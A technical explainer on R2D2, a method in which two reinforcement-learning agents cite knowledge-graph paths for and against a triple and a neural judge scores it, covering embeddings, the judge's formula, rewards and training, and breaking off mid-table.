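# Debate between AI agents over the truth of knowledge-graph facts, decided by a judge

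## What is a knowledge graph, and why have agents argue over its facts?

Debate over a knowledge graph is a method for deciding whether a stated fact is true. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as Michael Jordan and the profession of basketball player. In the debate, one AI agent searches the graph for evidence that a statement is true, and another for evidence that it is false. A judge, who may be a trained classifier, a language model or a person, sees little besides this evidence and decides whether the statement is true. *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first system of this kind, R2D2, short for "Reveal Relations using Debate Dynamics". R2D2 applied the idea of debate from AI safety research to an older problem that arose from efforts to fill gaps and correct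 errors in large databases of facts.

### Triples, relations and paths

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, one fact in the form (subject, relation, object). The subject and the object are entities: people, cities, films, genes, professions. The relation is a type of link, which most large graphs take from a fixed list. In a diagram each entity is a node, and each triple is an arrow, or edge, that runs from the subject to the object and carries the relation as its label. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, take the actor Leonard Nimoy as their example. A small graph along their lines has six edges:

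- (Leonard Nimoy, profession, actor)
- (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock)
- (Leonard Nimoy, starred in, Star Trek)
- (Spock, character in, Star Trek)
- (Leonard Nimoy, born in, Boston)
- (Boston, located in, USA)

A path is a chain of edges. One path here runs from Nimoy to Boston along "born in", then to the USA along "located in". The graph has no triple about Nimoy's citizenship, but this path is statistical evidence that he was an American citizen, since people born in American cities usually are.

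Edges point one way, and no edge leaves the USA in this graph, so a search that reaches the USA cannot continue. Systems that walk through a graph therefore give every relation an inverse. Alongside (Boston, located in, USA), they store a second edge from the USA back to Boston, labeled "located in, inverse". Inverse relations also let a path go from Nimoy to "actor" and then to another actor, so the system can compare an entity with others that share a property with it.

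### What the graph lacks and what it gets wrong

Real graphs are far larger than this one. Nickel and colleagues reported in 2015 that Google's Knowledge Graph, which feeds the company's search engine, already held 18 billion facts about 570 million entities. Real graphs are also very incomplete. Freebase, a large public graph of that period, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it, even though its own rules required one.

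A knowledge graph's accuracy and coverage depend heavily on who or what writes its triples. Experts who enter them by hand make few mistakes but are too slow to keep the graph up to date. Volunteers cover more topics, but unevenly. Programs that extract facts from web pages cover the most but also make the most mistakes. Even a graph with a low error rate can contain many false triples. Nickel and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of Freebase was accurate, but 1% of its 637 million facts would still be more than six million false triples.

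A knowledge graph can contain errors even when its sources are accurate. *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base* (Lao, Mitchell and Cohen, 2011) studies NELL, a program that extracted facts from the web around the clock. By March 2011 it had collected several million candidate facts but rated only about half a million of them with fairly high confidence. The paper gives the example of the name "Giants", which belongs to both a baseball team in San Francisco and a football team in New York. If a program puts both teams into one node, the graph contains a path from the football player Eli Manning, through the Giants, to Major League Baseball.

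The gaps are not random either. Some film databases list only the main actors. Wikipedia, a source for several graphs, listed 10,306 male American actors at the time of the 2015 review, but only 77 male Nigerian actors and no Nigerian actresses, although the review ranks Nigeria's film industry as the second largest in the world. Newer construction methods still leave gaps. According to *OMNIA* (2026), missing triples are particularly common in graphs that large language models build from text. In these cases, the graph contains both entities and the relation but lacks the statement that joins them, even though the source text implies it.

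A triple missing from the graph is treated as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. For example, if the graph has no "starred in" edge from Nimoy to Star Wars, only the closed-world assumption lets us conclude that he did not star in it. Hildebrandt and colleagues adopt the open-world assumption, and the 71% figure is reason enough to do so.

Freebase had some 40 million entities and 35,000 relation types, which allow more than 10<sup>19</sup> possible triples, and it stored fewer than one in ten billion of them. Nearly all the others are false, and a great many are nonsense, such as a triple that names a city's spouse or a film's blood type. Averaged over all possible triples, absence is therefore excellent evidence of falsehood, but it is much weaker evidence when the triple is plausible, as the ones people ask about are.

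Under the open-world assumption, a knowledge graph contains only positive knowledge (*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, 2022). Its triples state what is true, so an agent arguing against a claim will never find a triple that denies it. The agent has to argue from other facts that are hard to reconcile with the claim.

### Two tasks: classifying a triple and ranking candidates

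Triple classification is the task of deciding whether a given triple is true or false. Link prediction leaves the object blank and ranks the entities that might fill it. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with Toronto. Deciding whether (Toronto, located in, Canada) is true is triple classification, and ranking answers to (Toronto, located in, ?) is link prediction. Some researchers call the ranking task knowledge graph completion, and others use "link prediction" for any judgement about whether an edge exists.

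Agents need a definite statement to debate, so debate is a method of triple classification. The triple they debate is called the query triple. A system that gives each triple a numerical score can in principle both classify and rank triples. To classify them, its designers choose a cut-off and count every triple that scores above it as true. To rank them, they score every candidate object and sort the results, which takes a lot of computation when each score requires a whole debate. A ranking alone doesn't show whether any candidate is correct, since one comes first even when all of them are wrong.

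### Scores without reasons

Most machine learning methods for either task use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an entity or a relation. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until true triples score better than false ones.

TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed, is among the simplest of these models. It treats a relation as a displacement in space. Add the relation's numbers to the subject's numbers, and the result should land close to the object:

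score(s, p, o) = −distance(s + p, o)

Here s, p and o are the embeddings of subject, relation and object. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, Nimoy is (0.2, 0.5) and "born in" is (0.6, −0.3), so their sum is (0.8, 0.2). Boston is (0.7, 0.2) and Tokyo is (0.1, 0.9). If distance is the total of the differences in each position, Boston is 0.1 away from the sum and Tokyo is 1.4 away. The score is the negative of the distance, so Boston's −0.1 beats Tokyo's −1.4 and Boston is the more plausible birthplace.

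To learn such numbers, a model needs false triples to contrast with the true ones, and the graph supplies none. The usual remedy is the corrupted triple: take a true triple, replace its object with another entity, and presume that the result is false. (Bordes and colleagues sometimes replaced the subject instead.) For each pair, TransE's training reduces the quantity

max(0, γ + distance of the true triple − distance of the corrupted triple)

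where γ is a fixed margin. The quantity reaches zero once the true triple fits better than the corrupted one by at least γ, and from then on the pair has no further effect on the embeddings. Under the open-world assumption the presumption of falsehood will occasionally be mistaken, because the new triple may be a true one that the graph lacks.

DistMult, a model from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies where TransE adds. It takes the first number of the subject, the relation and the object and multiplies the three together, does the same at every other position, and adds up the products:

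score(s, p, o) = s₁p₁o₁ + s₂p₂o₂ + … + sₙpₙoₙ

DistMult always gives (Nimoy, born in, Boston) and (Boston, born in, Nimoy) the same score, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Despite this flaw, it did well. On a sample of Freebase with 14,951 entities, DistMult ranked the correct entity among its top ten candidates in 57.7% of Yang and colleagues' tests, compared with 53.9% for their own version of TransE.

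Either model gives the user a number. The best version of TransE for Freebase used fifty numbers per entity, and someone who doubts a score can look at the fifty numbers each for Nimoy, the relation and Boston and learn nothing from them. Nickel and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary embedding of Alec Guinness in which the first number stands for being a good actor, but they warn that the features a real model learns are typically hard to interpret. The score also can't be traced to a short list of stored facts. Training shifts Nimoy's numbers a little for every triple in which he appears, and the numbers for the other entities in those triples are also shifted by the triples they appear in. If one of the triples was false, the score doesn't show it. Hildebrandt and colleagues call most embedding methods "black boxes" for this reason.

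### Paths as evidence

Other methods keep the evidence visible by reasoning over paths. The Path Ranking Algorithm, which Lao and colleagues applied to NELL, sends random walks out from the subject along fixed sequences of relations. For the football player Hines Ward, the sequence "plays for team, team plays in league" leads to the Steelers and then to the NFL. The probability that such a walk ends at a given object is one piece of evidence, and a simple statistical model learns a weight for each sequence. People can read these sequences as rules. For example, a version trained on Freebase learned to predict which college someone attended from the school of the team that drafted the person. That rule was right every time it applied, but it found only about 1% of the true answers. The model also gave a large weight to where other people from the person's birthplace had studied, which was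 right only a tenth of the time.

Later systems replaced the random walk with an agent that learns where to go. *DeepPath* (Xiong, Hoang and Wang, 2017) used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes. Its agent starts with both ends of the path and receives rewards for reaching the object, for taking few steps, and for finding routes unlike its earlier ones. MINERVA, by Das and colleagues, handles the harder task of link prediction, in which the agent gets only the subject and the relation and receives a reward if it stops at the right answer. For example, to find who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Malala Yousafzai, such an agent can go from Yousafzai to the 2014 prize and then to its other winner, Kailash Satyarthi, and this route can also serve as an explanation of the answer.

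DeepPath and MINERVA explain only one side. Both reward an agent for reaching the object, and neither has an agent that looks for facts against the triple. Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that users need to see evidence for both positions to make a well-informed decision. That is plausible, but they offer it as a motive for their design and did not compare users who saw both sides with users who saw one.

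### From AI safety to a debate over triples

People can train an AI system by judging its answers, but this fails once the answers are too complicated for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human who knows less than either agent then decides which one said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss, so if the first recommends a holiday in Bali and hides the fact that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, the second has a reason to mention it. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. Researchers are still developing debate for safety purposes, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl,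 Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what remains to be solved before it could support a convincing argument that an AI system is safe.

R2D2 builds directly on a small experiment that Irving and colleagues also ran. Two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit, committed to different answers about which digit it was, and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else of the picture. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues hold that debate works only under this restriction.

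Hildebrandt and colleagues replaced the picture with a knowledge graph and the pixels with paths. Their agents can only choose edges that are already in the graph. The parallel is imperfect because a stored triple may be false, whereas a pixel is simply part of the picture. In a workshop paper on the same system, *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), they call the work a first step towards the debates in ordinary language that Irving and colleagues had in mind, since a path translates easily into a sentence.

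R2D2 was designed to classify triples about as accurately as embedding models do and to give users reasons they can inspect. It was not meant for supervising machines cleverer than their users. Designers often get readable reasons by using a simpler model and accepting more errors. R2D2 keeps its neural networks and has them select a few facts that a person can read. In the workshop paper's example, the system classifies (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) as false, and the user sees that one agent cited a triple placing Obama's birth in Kenya, probably picked up from an unreliable web page. The user can enter the correct birthplace, Hawaii, and the classification changes.

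## How does a debate over one triple run?

R2D2 takes in a query triple and puts out a score between 0 and 1, along with the paths on which the score rests. By this point training has fixed all the numbers in its networks, and a debate changes none of them. One debate runs as follows:

1. Both agents receive the whole query triple.
2. The supporting agent starts at the query's subject and walks two steps through the graph. These two steps are its first path.
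3. The opposing agent starts at the same subject and walks two steps of its own.
4. The agents do this twice more, always from the subject, which makes three rounds and six paths.
5. The judge takes in the six paths and computes the score.

Hildebrandt and colleagues used three debate rounds in every experiment. They tested path lengths of one, two and three steps and chose two, which worked best on every dataset.

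### How an agent picks its steps

An agent's walk is a series of choices. Before each choice, the agent's state consists of its current node and the query triple. This definition comes from MINERVA, except that R2D2's agents see all three parts of the query, because the object they argue about is already given.

The agent's possible actions are the edges that leave its current node, each made up of a relation and the node it leads to, such as (plays for, Chicago Bulls). Every node also has a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself, so an agent that needs only one step can stay where it is for the other. Das and colleagues put self-loops into MINERVA because some questions take fewer steps than others. They considered a separate "stop" action but found that the self-loop worked well enough. The workshop version of R2D2 did end each path with a stop action. The agent can also follow inverse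 edges, which Das and colleagues found important because they let an agent go back after a bad choice. In R2D2, however, a path has only two steps, so going out and back uses all of it.

An agent has many possible paths to choose from. The main test graph, FB15k-237, is a sample of Freebase with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples, mostly about culture, sports and politics. In the 272,115 triples set aside for training, Das and colleagues count an average of 19.74 edges per entity and a median of 14. The average is close to the number of triples divided by the number of entities, so it apparently leaves out the inverse edges, which would roughly double it. With 40 edges available at each step, an agent has 1,600 possible two-step paths and shows the judge three of them.

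An agent chooses edges using its policy, which gives every available edge a probability. The first part of the policy is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, the LSTM reads embeddings of the agent's previous action (the last relation and the node it led to) and of the query triple (its subject, relation and object). On FB15k-237, each of these five embeddings has 64 numbers, so the LSTM reads 320 numbers per step. At the first step there is no previous action, so zeros take its place. The summary covers only the agent's own moves, not anything the other agent has cited.

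Two further layers turn the summary into a description of the kind of edge to look for, and the system compares this description with each edge that is actually there:

probabilities = softmax(A · W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · h))

Here h is the LSTM's summary, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of A represents one available edge, so multiplying by A gives each edge a score, however many edges the node has. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

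In an invented example, Michael Jordan's node has only four edges, and the supporting agent's network gives a score of 2 to the Chicago Bulls, 1 to the Washington Wizards, 0 to the Chicago White Sox (a baseball team) and −1 to the film *Space Jam*. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the agent draws an edge at random with these probabilities. It will usually go to one of the basketball teams, but about one time in eleven it will go to the baseball team and produce a path that suits its opponent better.

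### The debate about Michael Jordan

Hildebrandt and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a debate over (Michael Jordan, has profession, basketball player). They show two rounds to keep the example short, so it has four paths instead of the six in their experiments.

The supporting agent opens with the path (Michael Jordan, plays for, Chicago Bulls) and (Chicago Bulls, team of, NBA). The first step places Jordan on a sports team, and the second identifies the sport, since the NBA is the National Basketball Association. The path never reaches the node "basketball player", but it still supports the claim because people in the graph who play for NBA teams are basketball players by profession.

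The opposing agent goes back to Jordan and cites (Michael Jordan, plays role in, Space Jam) and (Space Jam, has genre, children's movie). These triples suggest that Jordan is an actor, but the argument is weak because a basketball player can also appear in a film.

In the second round, the supporting agent cites (Michael Jordan, plays for, Washington Wizards) and (Washington Wizards, team of, NBA). This repeats the first argument with a different team, but it still adds support because the graph may contain errors. If one of the two "plays for" triples were false, the other would still link Jordan to the NBA.

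The opposing agent finishes with (Michael Jordan, plays for, Chicago White Sox) and (Chicago White Sox, team of, MLB), where MLB is Major League Baseball. This is the better of its two arguments. It uses the same two relations as the supporting agent's paths but leads to a competing profession. The opposing agent's policy does not take those paths as input, so the argument's resemblance to a reply comes from the graph and from training.

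The judge decides that the triple is true. The graph also records Jordan's gender and nationality, but neither agent uses them. In their experiments, Hildebrandt and colleagues kept the test triples and their inverses out of the graph during training. Otherwise, the supporting agent could have cited the claim itself.

### From six paths to one score

The judge and the two agents each have their own table of embeddings, so the Chicago Bulls have three different embeddings in one system. For each path, the judge joins its embeddings of the two relations and the two nodes they lead to, then appends its embeddings of the query's relation and object. Each embedding has 64 numbers, so the result has 384. A neural network called f turns these into 64 new numbers, which are the judge's representation of that path. The input includes the query because the same path can count for one claim and against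 another. For example, the Bulls path is evidence that someone is a basketball player and that the same person is not an opera singer.

The judge reads every path separately, adds up the results and computes the score from the sum:

yₖ = f(path k, query relation, query object)

score = sigmoid(w · ReLU(W · (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₆)))

W is a table of learned weights, and w is a list of them. Multiplying by w gives a single number x, which sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) maps to a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when x is zero, higher when x is positive and lower when x is negative.

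A toy case with two paths and two numbers per path shows the arithmetic. Let W be the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and let w be (1, −1), so the first number counts for the claim and the second against it. Suppose f gives (2, 0) for the supporting agent's path and (0, 1) for the opposing agent's.

- The sum is (2, 1).
- ReLU leaves it as it is, because neither number is negative.
- Multiplying by w gives 2 − 1 = 1.
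- The score is sigmoid(1) = 0.73.

The supporting path alone would have given sigmoid(2) = 0.88, and the opposing path alone sigmoid(−1) = 0.27.

Since a sum is the same in any order, the judge's score does not depend on the order of the paths, and the supporting agent gains no advantage with the judge by always going first. The order of the two steps within a path does matter, because f takes them in fixed positions. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proved that any function that ignores the order of a set's members can be written in the same form as the judge's score: transform each member, add up the results, and transform the sum. The theorem applies when the members come from a countable collection, as paths of fixed length in a finite graph do. It shows only that suitable transformations exist, so a network as small as R2D2's may still fail to learn them.

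The formula also applies the same network f to all six paths, and the input to f doesn't identify which agent cited each one. If the supporting agent strays to the White Sox, the judge treats that path exactly as it would if the opposing agent had cited it.

The algorithm doesn't stop an agent from repeating a path, and a path that appears twice is counted twice in the sum. If the opposing path (0, 1) in the toy case appeared in a second round, the sum would be (2, 2) and the score would fall from 0.73 to 0.5. The effect of repetition on the real judge depends on the judge's learned weights.

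In the toy case, each path raises or lowers the score by its own amount, but with other weights, paths can interact. Suppose W subtracts the second number from the first and puts zero in the second position, while w stays the same. A path that f maps to (2, 0) still scores 0.88 alone. A path that f maps to (0, 3) gives −3, which ReLU turns into zero, so alone it leaves the score at a neutral 0.5. Together the two paths sum to (2, 3), which W turns into −1 and ReLU then turns into zero, so the score is again 0.5. The judge's formula therefore allows a path that has no effect alone to cancel another, even though the agents cannot see which paths need cancelling.

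Hildebrandt and colleagues also tried a judge that processed the paths with a recurrent network, which can take their order into account. Its classifications and the agents' arguments were both worse. Zaheer and colleagues had found something similar in a much simpler task. They trained networks to add up at most ten digits, then tested them on as many as a hundred. A network that summed its outputs for the individual digits did better on the longer lists than two recurrent networks. The tasks are very different, but the order of digits doesn't affect their total, and the order of the paths probably makes little difference to R2D2's judgments, since neither agent reacts to the other.

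### From score to verdict

R2D2 counts a triple as true if its score is above a threshold, and as false otherwise. Hildebrandt and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the most correct answers on validation data, a set of triples kept apart for such choices, so it need not be 0.5. If the threshold were 0.8, the toy triple with its score of 0.73 would count as false.

The threshold suits the validation data, which contained equal numbers of true and false triples, each false one a plausible-looking corruption of a true one. If nine in ten candidate facts were false, R2D2 would probably do better with a higher threshold, because a triple with a middling score would be more likely to be false.

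The agents draw their steps at random, so a second debate over the same triple can bring up different paths and end with a different score. R2D2 therefore runs many debates and averages their scores before applying the threshold. The experiments used 50 debates per triple for triple classification and 100 per candidate for object ranking. Because the debates are independent draws, averaging 50 of them makes the random variation about seven times smaller (the square root of 50), and averaging 100 makes it ten times smaller. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the debates share, such as those caused by a false triple in the graph that both agents keep citing.

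The FB15k-237 test set has 20,466 true triples. With an equal number of false ones and 50 debates per triple, testing requires about two million debates. Each debate takes little compute, and Hildebrandt and colleagues report that testing took one to two hours on a machine with 48 processor cores.

Averaging also makes it harder for the user to see what the verdict is based on. The score of one debate is based on six paths, while a verdict from 50 debates is based on 300, although many of them will be the same. Someone who reads one debate sees only a sample of the evidence, and that debate's score may even fall on the other side of the threshold from the average.

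### What the judge can see

Six two-step paths contain at most twelve edges, so in a single debate the judge sees at most about one in 26,000 of the 310,116 triples in FB15k-237. It cannot search the graph or ask for another path. It also doesn't learn which edges the agents didn't choose, so it cannot tell whether an agent picked a path from hundreds of good ones or presented the only one it could find.

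The number of different facts is usually smaller than twelve. Hildebrandt and colleagues printed the paths of ten debates as sentences for a survey, with the name of the subject removed and the order shuffled. One of them is about whether "Person 4" has Austrian nationality, and its six paths are these:

- Person 4 directed the film *From Here to Eternity*.
- Person 4 directed *From Here to Eternity*, in which Ernest Borgnine performed.
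- Person 4 produced *A Man for All Seasons*, which is a Netflix title in the United Kingdom.
- Person 4 produced *A Man for All Seasons*, whose country of origin is the United Kingdom.
- Person 4 was born in Vienna, where Arnold Schönberg lived.
- Person 4 lived in Vienna, where Arnold Schönberg also lived.

The agents had room for twelve facts and used eight different ones. The first path has only one step, possibly because the agent used its other step on a self-loop. The birth in Vienna is good evidence, the British film is weak evidence the other way, and the Netflix listing is almost worthless. The judge correctly classified the claim as true.

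The judge does not see the subject of the triple. The input to f includes the query's relation and object but not its subject, and each path is given as a list of relations and the nodes they lead to, without its starting point. In the Jordan debate, the judge has to decide whether an unnamed person is a basketball player, given that the person plays for the Bulls, the Wizards and the White Sox and has a role in *Space Jam*. Hildebrandt and colleagues hid the subject so that the judge would decide from the agents' actions rather than the subject's embedding. This precaution makes sense because a judge with embeddings of the subject, relation and object has everything that TransE or DistMult uses to score a triple, so it could learn to do the same and ignore the paths.

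The published algorithm leaves a gap in this precaution. If an agent takes the self-loop on its first step, or walks from Jordan to the Bulls and back along the inverse edge, it ends a step at the subject, and the judge's embedding of Michael Jordan becomes part of the path. The judge isn't told that this node is the subject, but a self-loop in first position can only belong to the subject, and a network could learn that. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not report how often such paths occur.

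A judge can get useful information from the relation and the object without a path. The graph contains far more Americans than Austrians, so true triples about nationality name the USA much more often than Austria. Corrupted triples will have a different mix of countries if their replacements are drawn evenly from all the countries in the graph. A judge could then do better than chance by labeling triples that name the USA "true" and those that name rare countries "false", whatever the agents cited. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that their judge exploits skews in the data and suggest that the paths can help a user notice them, but a skew in the objects themselves would not show up in any path.

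### What the judge's embeddings contain

The judge's embeddings are one large exception to the limit of twelve edges, because they were trained on the graph and contain information about it that no path shows.

During training, the judge scores debates over many triples already known to be true or false. Each time, training slightly adjusts the embeddings of the entities in the paths to make the score more accurate. If paths through a certain person often appear in debates where the claim "is an actor" is true, that person's embedding will come to reflect that they are an actor. In later debates, the judge can use this information whenever the person appears in a path, even if no agent cites the person's profession.

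Hildebrandt and colleagues give the false claim (Nelson Mandela, has profession, actor) as an example. The supporting agent cites Mandela's friendship with Naomi Campbell and the fact that Campbell dated Leonardo DiCaprio. Neither edge is about acting, but FB15k-237 lists both Campbell and DiCaprio as actors, and people tend to have friends in their own line of work. The path is therefore relevant evidence to a judge whose embeddings reflect Campbell's and DiCaprio's professions, but it looks irrelevant to a reader who doesn't know who they are. The same reader can follow the opposing agent's path without any such background, because it starts with the edge from Mandela to the profession of lawyer.

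Hildebrandt and colleagues offer this as a conjecture about why some of the agents' arguments make no intuitive sense, and they did not test what the judge's embeddings contain. Research on other embeddings makes the conjecture credible. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) describes knowledge-graph embeddings as capturing implicit but statistically plausible patterns and facts, which a model then uses to infer new triples. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (2020) probed entity embeddings, which means trying to predict a property of an entity from its embedding alone. Most of the methods it compared encoded an entity's type so well that this could inflate the results of probes for other properties, since knowing the type is often enough to guess them.

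Those embeddings came from other training methods, so they show only that a list of numbers can easily hold such knowledge. To settle the matter, one could test R2D2's own judge by trying to predict DiCaprio's profession from its embedding of DiCaprio, or by swapping the embeddings of entities at random and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

FB15k-237 is a dense graph, but another test graph, WN18RR, has 40,943 entities and only 93,003 triples, so the agents find few edges to cite. Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore built R2D2+, a version of R2D2 that takes its embeddings from a TransE model and keeps them fixed. Its judge still receives six paths per debate, but the numbers that represent each node in those paths already summarize the node's other connections.

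The classifier in the handwritten-digit experiment had only the revealed pixels and its general knowledge of what digits look like. R2D2's judge gets its evidence about the subject from the paths, but it has encountered the Bulls, the NBA and Naomi Campbell many times before. Although the judge can look up only limited information during a debate, its prior knowledge of the graph is much less limited.

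## How are the agents trained, and do they answer each other?

The judge and both agents learn from the same triples, half of them true and half corrupted. After each debate, training compares the judge's score with the triple's true-or-false label and corrects the judge. The agents never receive the label, and their only feedback is how the judge scores the paths they cited.

### How the judge learns

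Training adjusts the judge's weights and embeddings to reduce the cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for a classifier whose output is a probability. For one triple it is

loss = −[φ · log t + (1 − φ) · log(1 − t)]

where t is the judge's score after all six paths, and φ is 1 for a true triple and 0 for a false one. One of the two terms is therefore always zero. A score of 0.73 gives a loss of −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the triple is true and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if it is false. Confident mistakes cost the most: a score of 0.99 for a false triple gives a loss of 4.6.

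Equation 9 of the R2D2 paper misprints this formula as φ log t + (1 − φ)(1 − log t). Minimizing the printed version would train the judge to score true triples near 0 and false triples near 1, because log t is smallest when t is near 0 and 1 − log t is smallest when t is 1. Hildebrandt and colleagues call the loss cross-entropy in the text, so the intended formula is clear.

They also add a penalty that grows with the squares of the judge's weights. It discourages the large weights networks tend to develop when they memorize their training examples.

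### What each agent earns

The judge has a second job, which is to grade the agents' work. It scores every path alone, using the same networks that produce the verdict:

path score = w · ReLU(W · y)

Here y is the output of f for that one path. This is the verdict formula applied to one path instead of the sum of six, without the final sigmoid, so the result can be any number. The supporting agent earns the score of each path it cites, and the opposing agent earns the negative of the score of each path it cites. An agent's reward for a debate is the total over its three paths. If the supporting agent cites a path that scores 2, it earns 2 for that path, and if the opposing agent cites one that scores −1, it earns 1.

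In the workshop version, Hildebrandt and colleagues used a score between 0 and 1 as the reward, while the later formula has no upper limit. With the bounded reward, an agent that is already persuasive gains little by finding a better path. Improving a path from 3 to 6 on the unbounded scale would raise the reward only from 0.95 to 0.998.

The agents' reward does not include whether the triple is true, so an agent that defends a false claim with a persuasive path gets the same reward as one that defends a true claim equally well. The judge's loss is computed only on sums of six paths, but the judge is then used in training to score single paths. Those scores probably still track the strength of the evidence, but no part of training checks them.

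### How rewards change an agent's choices

The agents learn by REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. An agent tries some paths, and training makes its choices more likely if the reward was better than usual and less likely if it was worse:

change in weights = η · (G − b) · ∇ log π

G is the agent's reward for the debate, b is a baseline, and η is a small step size. Moving the network's weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the choices the agent just made more likely. In R2D2, b is a moving average of earlier rewards, and training runs 20 debates over each triple to get a steadier estimate.

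In the earlier example, the supporting agent chooses among four edges at Michael Jordan's node. If its average reward has been 1 and this time it walks to the White Sox and earns −0.5, then G − b is −1.5. If the update acted directly on the scores of the four edges, with a step size of 0.1, the probability of choosing the White Sox would fall from about 9% to 7%, and that of choosing the Bulls would rise from 64% to 67%. The real update changes weights that the agent uses at every node, so a low reward for walking to the White Sox also affects how it argues about other athletes.

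The baseline makes learning less erratic. Without it, if all rewards were positive, every path an agent tried would become more likely, and good paths would overtake bad ones only because their probability rose more each time.

Training also gives the agents a small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With four edges, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent always makes the same choice, to 1.39, when all four are equally likely. In the Jordan example it is 0.95. Hildebrandt and colleagues multiply entropy by 0.02 on FB15k-237, which would make the bonus in this example about 0.02, compared with rewards of 1 or 2. The bonus is meant to keep the agents exploring, since an agent that always went to the Bulls would never learn what rewards the other edges lead to.

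The entropy bonus may also help explain why, as Hildebrandt and colleagues noticed, the first step of an agent's path often contains most of the relevant information and later steps often look irrelevant. In their survey, one path about whether a person was a Methodist links the person to Caucasian ethnicity, and then links that ethnicity to testicular cancer as a risk factor. They suggest that the judge may ignore later steps, in which case the agents would get no meaningful reward for choosing them well. This pattern could sustain itself, because if the second edge doesn't affect the reward, only the entropy bonus shapes the choice, and it favors choosing at random. A judge that gets random second steps would then gain little from learning to use them.

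### Judge first, then turns

An untrained judge would give the agents meaningless rewards, since its path scores would depend on random weights. Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore freeze the agents for the first part of training. The agents still cite paths, but only the judge learns. After that, the judge and the agents learn in alternating phases.

The labels affect the agents only through the alternation between training the judge and training the agents. Suppose the supporting agent learns that naming a person's actor friends persuades the judge that the person is an actor. It will use such paths for false claims as well as true ones. In the judge's next training phase, these paths appear in debates labeled true and debates labeled false, so the judge learns to give them less weight, and the agent then gets less reward for using them. The judge can learn to discount a misleading kind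 of path this way, but only over many debates.

### Two searches, one judge

The agents do not answer each other within a debate. Neither an agent's policy nor its reward depends on its opponent's paths. Each agent solves a separate search problem, and the two problems affect each other only because the judge is trained on both agents' paths.

One published debate is about whether Richard Feynman was a US national. The supporting agent cites Feynman's residence in Queens, which is in the USA. The opposing agent cites Feynman's Russian ethnicity and the fact that Russians live in Tajikistan. This path doesn't answer the supporting agent, because it gives no reason why living in Queens doesn't make a person American. The opposing agent would have been just as likely to choose it if its opponent had cited Feynman's employer.

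The rewards also discourage rebuttals that the graph could support. Suppose the opposing agent cites Jordan's role in *Space Jam*, and the graph records that he appeared in the film as himself. That fact weakens the suggestion that he is a professional actor, but by itself it is weak evidence that he is a basketball player. The supporting agent would get almost no reward for citing it, and more for naming a second NBA team he played for.

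An agent gets a higher reward for repeating its best path than for citing different ones. If that path scores 2, citing it three times gives a reward of 6, more than the agent would get from citing its best, second-best and third-best paths once each. Only the entropy bonus encourages variety.

The two rewards also don't sum to zero. In the earlier example, the supporting agent earned 2 and the opposing agent earned 1. If the opposing agent improved its path from −1 to −3, its reward would rise to 3 and the supporting agent's would still be 2. So neither version of R2D2 is a zero-sum game, although the original argument for debate relies on the game being zero-sum.

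Agents that respond to each other can be trained with much the same method. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, also used REINFORCE with a baseline to train two agents that debate an image classifier's output. One agent argues for the classifier's first choice of class and the other for its second. Their arguments are features of the image. Each agent chooses its next feature based on everything both sides have contributed, and its reward after each turn depends on all the features so far. Neither agent can repeat an argument, and the debate stops when the agents agree or when new features are too similar to old ones. The debate has no outside judge and was designed to explain a classifier's decisions, so the results don't show whether a similar design would make R2D2 more accurate.

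R2D2 may lose little by leaving out rebuttals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which one language model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticized it. Most of the benefit to the judge came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse. Debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. However, the judge in those debates could see the relevant information. R2D2's judge sees only the paths that the agents select, so it is harder for it to detect a misleading selection, and a rebuttal that pointed out the omission might help more.

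### When a path's reward and its effect disagree

Rewarding each path separately has another consequence because of the ReLU in the judge's formula. Suppose W is the identity, w is (1, −1), and f turns the supporting agent's path into (3, 1) and the opposing agent's path into (−5, 0).

| Paths before the judge | Sum | After ReLU | Result | Score after sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting path alone | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | +2 | 0.88 |
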